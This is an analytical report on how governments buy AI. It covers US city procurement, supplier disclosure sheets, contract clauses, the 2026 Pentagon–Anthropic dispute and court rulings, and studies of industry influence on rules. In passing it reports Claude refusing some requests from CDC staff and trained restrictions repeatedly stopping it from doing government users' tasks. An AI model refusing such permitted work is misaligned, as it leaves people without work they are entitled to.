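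Mullins thinks good businesses avoid this kind of dependence. She cites a 2007 McKinsey study in which the best-performing banks outsourced selectively and spent less on outsourced IT than others. Keeping skills in-house may have made them better banks, or well-run banks may have needed less outside help. Private companies also struggle with systems like the Air Force's. According to Bliss, business publications judged about two-thirds of such projects in the 1990s to be unsuccessful.

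### American cities and British councils

The best evidence on AI specifically comes from local government. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, most of them in IT or innovation departments, between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves.

Many AI purchases in these cities bypassed a formal tender. City rules let employees buy cheap items at their own discretion with a government card, because small purchases are assumed to carry small risks. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. Cities also accepted donated tools and "piggybacked" on contracts that other governments had negotiated. An employee who buys a chatbot with a card usually accepts the supplier's standard terms, and the city's AI specialists may never hear of it. A tool that costs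 almost nothing can therefore escape scrutiny. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI enters government in these ways. They may be right, but they relied on interviews about purchases rather than a count.

When specialists did get involved, many were unsure what to ask. Sales representatives did much of the teaching and didn't always volunteer basic information. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would invent answers. Knowing what to ask didn't always help. A privacy specialist said that her department asked suppliers for accuracy measures but couldn't tell whether the numbers were good.

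Other suppliers cited intellectual property and refused to answer when cities asked how accuracy varied between demographic groups or whether the supplier would train its models on city data. The supplier of one gunshot detector provided neither performance results nor advice on measuring performance, so city staff devised their own measures. Another city had trouble reaching its supplier and discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

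Some cities turned down or dropped products that used AI. An official named in the study as Rebecca asked a supplier how well its model performed and was told that this was "proprietary". Under city policy that answer was unacceptable and she had the power to stop the purchase, so she did. Another city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker. In cities where the officials reviewing AI could only advise, purchases often went ahead after similar refusals. Those officials had recognised the problem, so they lacked authority more than expertise.

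Johnson and colleagues found their first cities through professional contacts and admit that the sample leans towards large ones. Small towns probably have fewer specialists, so the study may understate how unprepared local governments are.

The British evidence points to a different obstacle. *Fault Lines* draws on 17 interviews from June to August 2025 with practitioners, policymakers and technical specialists, and takes services for children with special educational needs as its case. One participant said that councils were "sort of at the mercy of vendors to an extent", meaning that suppliers don't necessarily act on councils' feedback in good time. Another described a very small number of specialist suppliers that innovate little and want to charge councils for adding their own AI.

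*Fault Lines* attributes both complaints to large technology monopolies, but the second is about specialist firms in a small market and has little to do with Microsoft's £1 billion in contracts. These councils don't seem to lack knowledge, since they know which features they want. They have trouble getting them because there are few other suppliers.

### Supplier fact sheets and contract clauses

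A standard questionnaire could help buyers who don't know what to ask. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, publishes an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about how a supplier built and tested its system. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies, and on 39 completed FactSheets.

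Public bodies wanted to use the FactSheets to check products before buying, but many suppliers treated them as marketing or a formality. The answers often lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer would need. Suppliers held back partly because the coalition keeps a public registry of the answers, and they feared legal risk and helping competitors. The coalition mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete, leaving each government to judge whether it is accurate. A town with nobody who can assess an accuracy figure therefore gains little from getting it in a standard format. Kuehnert and colleagues still think FactSheets are useful for starting a conversation with a supplier.

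All the suppliers in the study had some connection with the coalition or its members, and suppliers must fill in a FactSheet to join. Companies that avoid the coalition may well disclose less.

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyses AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It classes 77% of provisions as boilerplate and finds that 5.3% address transparency, 3.0% cybersecurity and 2.4% fairness and accountability. Some of the contracts run for ten years or more, so a weak clause can stay in force through several generations of AI models.

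The percentages are hard to interpret because they count provisions rather than contracts. If a typical contract had 20 provisions, 5.3% would average about one transparency provision per contract, which might be enough if well written. The same percentage could also mean a few contracts have many and most have none. Boilerplate may also be useful, since it may include the state's standard right to end the contract or keep its data.

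The Federation of American Scientists warns that cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it, can spread poor terms to many places at once. It can also spread good terms, and a town with no AI specialist may do better with terms that a large state's lawyers negotiated than with terms it negotiated itself.

### Whether lost expertise is the cause

Interviews can show how a purchase went and why the people involved think it went that way, but not how it would have gone with a better-informed buyer. City employees also have some reason to blame suppliers for purchases they regret, and Johnson and colleagues did not interview the suppliers. Contract texts don't show why a term is missing or whether anyone enforced the terms that were included. If a contract gives the city no right to test a product, the city may not have thought to ask for one, the supplier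 may have refused, or a lawyer may have copied an old template.

These problems need different remedies. Training would help a buyer who didn't know what to ask, but a council with only two suppliers to choose from needs more competition, and reviewers who can only advise need a veto. The American interviews include examples of ignorance and of missing authority, while the British ones mainly describe a shortage of suppliers. The Air Force is the clearest case of harm from ignorance, because two reviews traced the failure to what officials didn't understand, and the Navy's example shows that a military service could do better.

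An agency may also outsource because it lacks engineers, and then lose its remaining engineers because the interesting work has gone to a contractor. Mullins and Burton both describe something like this cycle. To measure it, researchers would need agencies that lost expertise for reasons unrelated to their contracts. The second Trump administration may have created some when, in its first weeks, it dissolved 18F, a team of technologists inside GSA. Researchers could check whether agencies that had relied on 18F later attracted fewer bidders or accepted worse terms than similar agencies that had not. They would have to account for the wider cuts to the federal workforce in the same period. No such study seems to exist yet.

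The same administration also tried to reduce its dependence on consultants. In February 2025 GSA asked agencies to review their contracts with ten consulting firms, which were due to receive more than $65 billion in 2025 and later years. It also asked that a senior official at each agency vouch in writing for every contract the agency kept. Burton supported the aim but expected many agencies to defend contracts that their staff couldn't explain. Agencies that can't judge a supplier's work will have trouble deciding whether they need that supplier.

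### Skills that public pay cannot buy

Defenders of outsourcing reply that the state could never hire people with these skills. Burton himself says contractors can pay engineers far more than the government does, and the gap is probably widest for people who can build frontier models. Sinha accepts that specialised outside firms can make public services more efficient and spare governments a large initial investment. Toh and Mullins also want the Pentagon to keep buying commercial technology where that saves money or brings in new ideas.

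GovTech's *Iowa Tech Overhaul Shifts State IT to Managed Service Model* (2026) reported in June that Iowa was handing its daily IT operations to two providers and expected to save more than half a billion dollars over ten years. That figure is a projection, and part of the saving may come from retiring old equipment, which Iowa could have done without outsourcing. Still, a small state may reasonably decide that other work matters more than running data centres.

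The argument is strong for building AI and weaker for judging it. A state government doesn't need to train its own version of Claude, but it needs someone who can tell whether a chatbot gives correct answers about unemployment benefits. One or two people can do a lot of that work. Suppose an engineer costs a state $300,000 a year, well above normal public pay. Over a five-year, $50 million contract, that comes to $1.5 million, or 3% of the price. The engineer could save that much by spotting one unnecessary feature. In Burton's story of the engineer who retires and comes back as a contractor, the government pays for the higher salary anyway, and the engineer works for the supplier.

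Outside firms don't always have the skills either, as CSC's shortage of Oracle specialists shows. Government also can't buy some of the knowledge it lacks. The Air Force needed to know how its own supply system worked, and its own staff were in the best position to find out. Public bodies can do some technical work too. The city with the gunshot detector evaluated it, and Canadian departments report that they built more of their AI systems than vendors did, though some of the systems they built may run on rented models.

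A government could instead hire independent experts to check what it buys, but who pays them matters a great deal. Federal agencies already rely on outside assessors to verify cloud companies' security claims, but Dudley reports that those companies pay the assessors, who therefore have a reason to keep them happy. Early on, the Trump administration's cost-cutters targeted the small federal office meant to ensure that cloud services are secure.

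## Who decides how purchased AI may be used

Even an agency with skilled staff and plenty of suppliers may not be allowed to use a product as it wishes. AI companies mostly rent out their models, and the usage terms in the contract limit what the customer may do. In 2026 a disagreement over two of these terms led the Pentagon to ban Anthropic, whose Claude models it had used since 2024.

### What the supplier of a rented model controls

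The supplier's control depends largely on where the model runs.

| Arrangement | Can the supplier block a request? | Can the supplier change the model? | What if the supplier withdraws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier runs the model on its own systems | Yes, as the request arrives | Yes, at any time | The service stops |
| The supplier delivers a copy to a government or contractor cloud | Only by training the model to refuse | Only by delivering a new version | The copy still works, but the agency gets no new versions and may lose the right to use it |
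| The agency downloads an open-weight model | Only by training the model to refuse | No | The agency keeps its copy |

The Pentagon used Claude under the second arrangement. Judge Rita Lin describes it in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), her August ruling in one of two lawsuits Anthropic brought. Anthropic delivered a model called Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a contractor, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each version before approving it. After that, Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", so Anthropic would probably not have known if an officer had broken it.

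Training gives a supplier more control than a contract does. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to follow a written set of principles. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the September ruling in the other lawsuit by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, mentions that such restrictions more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users.

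A supplier can also withdraw, as Google did from the Maven targeting programme in 2018. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that open-weight models give governments the most control, because a company that changes its policy can't take away a copy the government already holds. Open weights do protect against withdrawal, but a government also wants next year's model and still needs a supplier for it. The appeals court used the same point against Anthropic, reasoning that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber" and that Anthropic would therefore keep shaping what the Pentagon used.

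### From the 2025 contract to the ultimatum

When the Pentagon awarded Anthropic up to $200 million in July 2025, Anthropic's terms for defence work were already looser than its terms for the public. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance with these limits in force, after 18 months of vetting.

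The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its whole staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In his January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include language similar to "all lawful uses".

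Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for a job in which a mistake could be so serious. He defended the limit on surveillance by citing Anthropic's concern that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law "was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable.

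The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). It objected to a company having a say in military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. If that is what they proposed, he had good reason to worry, since waiting for a supplier's approval could delay the response to an attack. But the call would have been a way to relax the limits, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operational decisions.

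Michael also cited an incident involving the US operation on 3 January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the appeals court's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the case identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid. Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to how the Pentagon had used Claude. The evidence before Lin didn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, the ethics of the operation or Claude's ability to do the work.

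On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out in the order that the designation would treat Anthropic as a danger, while the threat to use the Act implied that the company was essential to national security.

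Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

### The designation and the replacement deals

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to do so. He accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He wrote that the company's real aim was "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

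A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a company from its contracts and subcontracts because someone might sabotage or manipulate the company's products. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, later argued that officials typically reserve the label for companies from adversary countries. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying they were "very close here", but no agreement followed.

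OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Amodei called the reported safeguards in that deal "safety theater" in an internal memo obtained by the news site The Information. By May the Pentagon had signed agreements with six AI companies for classified work, according to a headline in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground* (2026). Toh and Mullins report that the new deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. Hegseth was therefore right that other companies would supply AI on terms closer to his.

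### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two laws and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go to the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March, Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military buying during an active conflict. The two courts later reached opposite decisions on the full cases.

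| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on national security systems | A 2018 law on federal technology supply chains |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage or other subversion | Sabotage or other manipulation |
| Does the law cover Anthropic? | No | Yes, by 2–1 |
| Main reason for the Pentagon's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
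| Result | Designation, contractor boycott and most agency bans unlawful | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. Writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, Judge Gregory Katsas held that the broader 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, it could "manipulate" what the Pentagon used even with good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" appears in the law alongside words such as "sabotage", she thought it covered deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 provision, so both rulings can be right on this point.

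The disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. Lin found that Hegseth and Trump had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had publicly denounced the company's "arrogance", and Michael wrote his four-page risk assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. In it, Michael complained that Anthropic had dealt with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that the company might tamper with a future version. They conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

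The appeals court concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute. The February ultimatum supports this view, because Hegseth had offered to spare Anthropic the designation if it signed. But the dispute doesn't explain why he also tried to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military. The dispute probably explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, and Anthropic's public defiance probably explains why the ban was so broad.

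Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Dunbar told the appeals court in May that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. The Pentagon's supporters consider this insufficient because contractors might still build Claude into military systems. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

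On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued in the petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for such a forecast. As of late November the court had not ruled on the request, and Anthropic could sell to most civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon.

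### How long it took to remove Claude

Civilian agencies that offered Claude as a staff chatbot could cut it off quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" only on 2 March, after it had adopted Claude. It later bought Claude again.

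The Pentagon needed much longer. In early March its chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Within two weeks Reuters reported that military users said dropping Claude was "not so easy". In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to a leaked memo reported in TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

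The Pentagon stopped using Claude slightly later than planned. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the Pentagon was about to move its classified work off Anthropic. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean article that relays a BBC report of 5 October, says the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by then. It had planned to finish by the end of August but was late because several systems contained the model. 정 calls the delay about two months, but the dates suggest about five weeks.

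Toh and Mullins wrote three weeks later that it was "far from clear" that the military had stopped relying on Anthropic's technology. The two news reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, so they are weak evidence about the situation in October. But outsiders can't inspect classified systems, and no one has published a comparison of how well the replacements do the work Claude did.

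Removal was slow partly because Claude had reached the government inside other companies' products, so an agency could use it without a contract with Anthropic. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, list Palantir's platforms, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock, a service for renting models. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". They were arguing for Anthropic and had reason to stress the disruption.

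Goodwin and Salem add that a ban on everything made with Claude's help would be nearly impossible to enforce, because nobody can reliably tell afterwards which software Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, helped to write. This matters less for government dependence, since finished software keeps running even if its programmers can no longer use Claude.

The government also kept working with Anthropic while it was removing Claude. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. According to news reports at the time, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use it. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. It may also mean that some parts of the government found the company's best model too useful to refuse.

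### Palantir's place beneath the model

One of the systems that contained Claude was the Maven Smart System, a command platform that Palantir owns and licenses to the military. According to Toh and Mullins, it combines data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and its AI tools turn the data into targeting recommendations. The US military has used the platform for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Claude helped sort and analyse the data, and the platform's tools also include OpenAI's models.

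The Pentagon can change the model in Maven and keep the platform. If a dispute ended its work with Palantir, it would have to replace the software that connects the data, the models and the people who use them, and might have to retrain every command that relies on that software. The Pentagon replaced Claude within seven months. Replacing Maven would probably take much longer, though nobody has tried.

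The Maven programme lost two important AI suppliers, Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026, and continued both times. That is good evidence that the Pentagon can replace companies that supply models and image analysis. Palantir gained from Google's departure and kept its position after Anthropic's. It doesn't seem to have used that position to restrict what the military does, and no public dispute has tested whether it could.

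Anthropic often supplied the military through Palantir, which also complicated the quarrel. An Anthropic executive with a question about an operation could ask Palantir instead of the Pentagon, and a remark from one supplier to the other became part of the government's case that Anthropic was a security risk.

### Whether Anthropic held a veto

Michael summarized the dispute by saying that military policy can't be "in the hands of one private company". Claude was the first frontier model on the military's classified networks. While no rival was approved there, limiting Claude nearly amounted to limiting what the military could do with such models. Training could also add limits that no contract mentioned.

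But Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or stop a particular use, and nobody has identified an operation that the company prevented. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Anthropic's refusal mattered only until the Pentagon had that supplier, whereas a veto would have bound the government for as long as Anthropic chose.

Goodwin and Salem dislike the Pentagon's position but attribute almost as much power to Anthropic as Hegseth did. They write that the company's resolve, rather than any law, prevented the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon denied planning such a use, and if it had planned one, it could have used another company's model. Anthropic decided what Claude could be used for under its contracts, but this was far less power than control over military policy.

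### The state's power to punish and replace

The government could harm Anthropic much more than Anthropic could harm it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company was still speaking freely. Judge Lin attributed this to her injunction, which had kept most of the measures from taking full effect.

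Even so, the government needed Anthropic's help. In the post announcing the ban, Hegseth also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. The government would not have needed to make that threat if it could have stopped using Anthropic's services at once.

The Pentagon replaced Claude about seven months after the ban, which is strong evidence against lasting dependence on Anthropic. It is weaker evidence that the replacement was inexpensive or easy, because the Pentagon has not published the cost, and even a few months of disruption may have mattered during the conflict with Iran. Several companies had comparable models and wanted the work, and a supplier with fewer rivals would be harder to replace.

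Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon had enough leverage to change the other's position on the two disputed terms, so Anthropic lost the business and the Pentagon lost the model. The punishment may have had more effect on other companies than on Anthropic. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. OpenAI and other suppliers may have accepted the Pentagon's terms because they agreed with them or wanted the revenue, but since February they have also known that they could be punished for refusing.

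### Policy by contract

Both sides were negotiating over questions that a legislature could have settled. For example, if the law lets an agency buy Americans' location records from a data broker, a team of analysts might study a few hundred people, but an AI model could profile everyone in the records. Anthropic's terms would forbid this as mass surveillance, while a contract for all lawful uses would allow it. Either way, Congress would not have considered whether a law written with human analysts in mind should cover the model.

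The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters elect the president and Congress, but not Amodei. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". A contract for all lawful uses also leaves Congress free to forbid any use. But when the law doesn't address a use, the decision passes to the officials who want to use the technology.

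Goodwin and Salem think procurement is a poor way to decide how AI may be used. When an agency writes a regulation, it normally has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments, and career civil servants do much of the work. Political appointees can dominate a contract negotiation, and the public has no right to take part. Two courts reviewed the designation within seven months, so Goodwin and Salem go too far in saying the outcome is left to "unreviewable discretion". But neither court had to decide whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

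A rule in a contract is also fragile. Anthropic's two limits applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon escaped them by changing suppliers. A future secretary could accept the same limits from OpenAI without asking Congress, and the next could drop them. Chuck Flint of the Coalition for Affordability and Prosperity argued in the Washington Examiner that the parties should have settled their terms before signing the first contract. That might have prevented the quarrel, but a company and a government department would still have decided how the AI could be used.

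Of the three explanations, policy by contract fits the facts best, because it holds regardless of which side was right. It is less alarming than a corporate veto, since Congress can take back the decision at any time. Goodwin and Salem cite a section of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019 that restricts federal purchases from certain Chinese companies. Agencies implemented that section through procurement rules. Goodwin and Salem suggest that Congress could similarly bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or require the Pentagon to certify that it does not use purchased AI for either purpose. Congress would then have to define mass surveillance, a term that Anthropic and the Pentagon tried to define by email for three months.

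## How suppliers influence the rules they are bought under

Anthropic openly fought the Pentagon's terms and lost the business. Suppliers can also lobby, advise or hire officials to try to change the terms before anyone signs a contract. There is plenty of evidence that they try, but it is harder to establish whether this changes officials' decisions and, if so, whether dependence is the reason.

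### What policy experts say about company influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024 about how companies influence US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of such models. Each interviewee saw a table of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements.

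| Channel | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions officials consider) | 15 |
| Advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, events) | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Control of information about AI systems | 9 |
| Technical or social status | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Private threats | 0 |

The numbers count the interviews that raised each channel and don't measure how well it works. Showing people a table of possible answers also makes them more likely to give those answers. But no expert said that companies were threatening to withhold a product, which is interesting because such a threat is the most direct way to use leverage.

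According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Industry had hired 85% of them. The count does not measure what the lobbyists obtained, and some of their employers may use AI rather than sell it.

As an example of agenda-setting, interviewees said companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulating AI so that the United States can win an "AI arms race" with China. If officials learned from suppliers to see AI as a race, suppliers also prompted some of the government's haste in buying it.

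One well-documented route by which suppliers could have influenced the rules is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon were members. According to *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), a report by the British think tank Common Wealth, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It recommended that the government pay for research that companies and universities would mostly carry out, and that the Pentagon be ready for AI by 2025. Companies represented on the commission stood to gain from this advice, though it may still have been sound. In 2018 it would have been hard to find people who understood AI well and had no connection to the industry.

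Officials who take advice from suppliers regularly have to separate useful information from points that serve the supplier. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange, where former senior officials hired by the exchange gave Congress "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. A legislator without technical staff may not be able to tell the two apart. Companies sometimes help pay for such staff, and one interviewee thought that technical expertise in congressional offices makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be a subtle form of capture, or it could mean that better-informed offices write better laws.

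People also move between government and AI companies. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the European Union's AI Act that would have covered the company. The French case is stronger evidence of influence because it involves a particular rule, whereas an extra seat at a forum only shows access. The experts disagreed about how much these moves mattered in 2024, though several expected more of them once there were AI regulations to interpret.

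Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured. The researchers count industry influence as regulatory capture only when it results in a policy outcome that harms the public interest, and they warn against declaring capture while the debate over regulation continues. Their interviewees mostly worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three talked about companies using regulation to keep out competitors, which was Stigler's original concern.

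### Counting capture in news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reach a much more alarming conclusion and urge policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, bribery, hyping technology and ignoring existing laws, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection the researchers and their colleagues had built up while following the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories, sampled from a search covering three periods around international AI summits.

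Two researchers read each article and marked every mechanism they saw. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. For example, one researcher had marked a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label.

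The final count was 249 instances, and all but 11 of the articles contained at least one. Nearly half the articles also contained an argument that the researchers regard as a justification for capture. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest, including the AI race, requires lighter regulation.

The results depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but only 3% of the Reuters stories. Staff moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The Reuters figures better reflect ordinary news coverage, but much lobbying happens in private, so news coverage is a poor guide to it.

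The count also includes many cases that Wei and colleagues would not call capture. A company that exaggerates what its product can do is counted as using a mechanism, whether or not any official believed it. So is a company that breaks competition law, even if the regulator catches and fines it, which would suggest that the regulator is doing its job. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms affect regulation. Their list of 249 instances of possible influence is therefore useful for deciding what to investigate, but not as a count of captured decisions.

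Both studies mainly examine how governments regulate AI companies. Following one set of government purchasing terms from the first draft to the last helps show whether suppliers can change such terms.

### The federal contract clause on AI

GSA circulated a standard contract clause for AI in January 2026 and a fuller draft on 6 March. The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a great deal of control over what it bought:

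- The government could use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system could not refuse a request because of the supplier's own policies, though the supplier did not have to retrain its model.
- Suppliers could use only American AI, with no foreign components.
- They could not train models on government data, and had to let agencies export all of it, including past conversations, in open formats.
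- They had to try to make their systems follow "unbiased AI principles", which ruled out favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".
- The government could test a system with its own benchmarks at any time and suspend it until problems were fixed.

The first of these terms would have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic for every agency that bought through GSA. The law firm Venable, in *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), saw the draft as a follow-up to the action against the company. But the exception for retraining would have left a large gap, because Claude could still have refused whatever Anthropic had trained it to refuse.

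Suppliers immediately criticised the broad scope of GSA's draft clause and its ban on foreign AI, among other things, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). GSA postponed the clause, citing industry requests for more time, and published a revision on 17 June.

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two drafts. In the second, GSA limited the government's licence to the work described in each contract and to features the supplier already sold commercially. It asked suppliers to "maximize" their use of American models, where the first draft had required them to use only American ones. It exempted AI built into common products such as word processors, promised not to demand source code or model weights, and gave suppliers a chance to fix a problem before it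 ended a contract over bias. It dropped the reference to diversity but kept the unbiased AI principles. Crowell & Moring list no change to the requirement for exportable data, the term that would most help an agency leave a supplier.

Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) notes that the narrower licence was still irrevocable for as long as the work lasted. A supplier would therefore have had no right to withdraw its model partway through a contract, though it could still have refused to sign the next one.

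### What suppliers still opposed

GSA received more than 75 comments on the revision by early August. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but wanted a clearer scope and a phased introduction (PSC, 2026). Will (2026) describes the larger companies' objections in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

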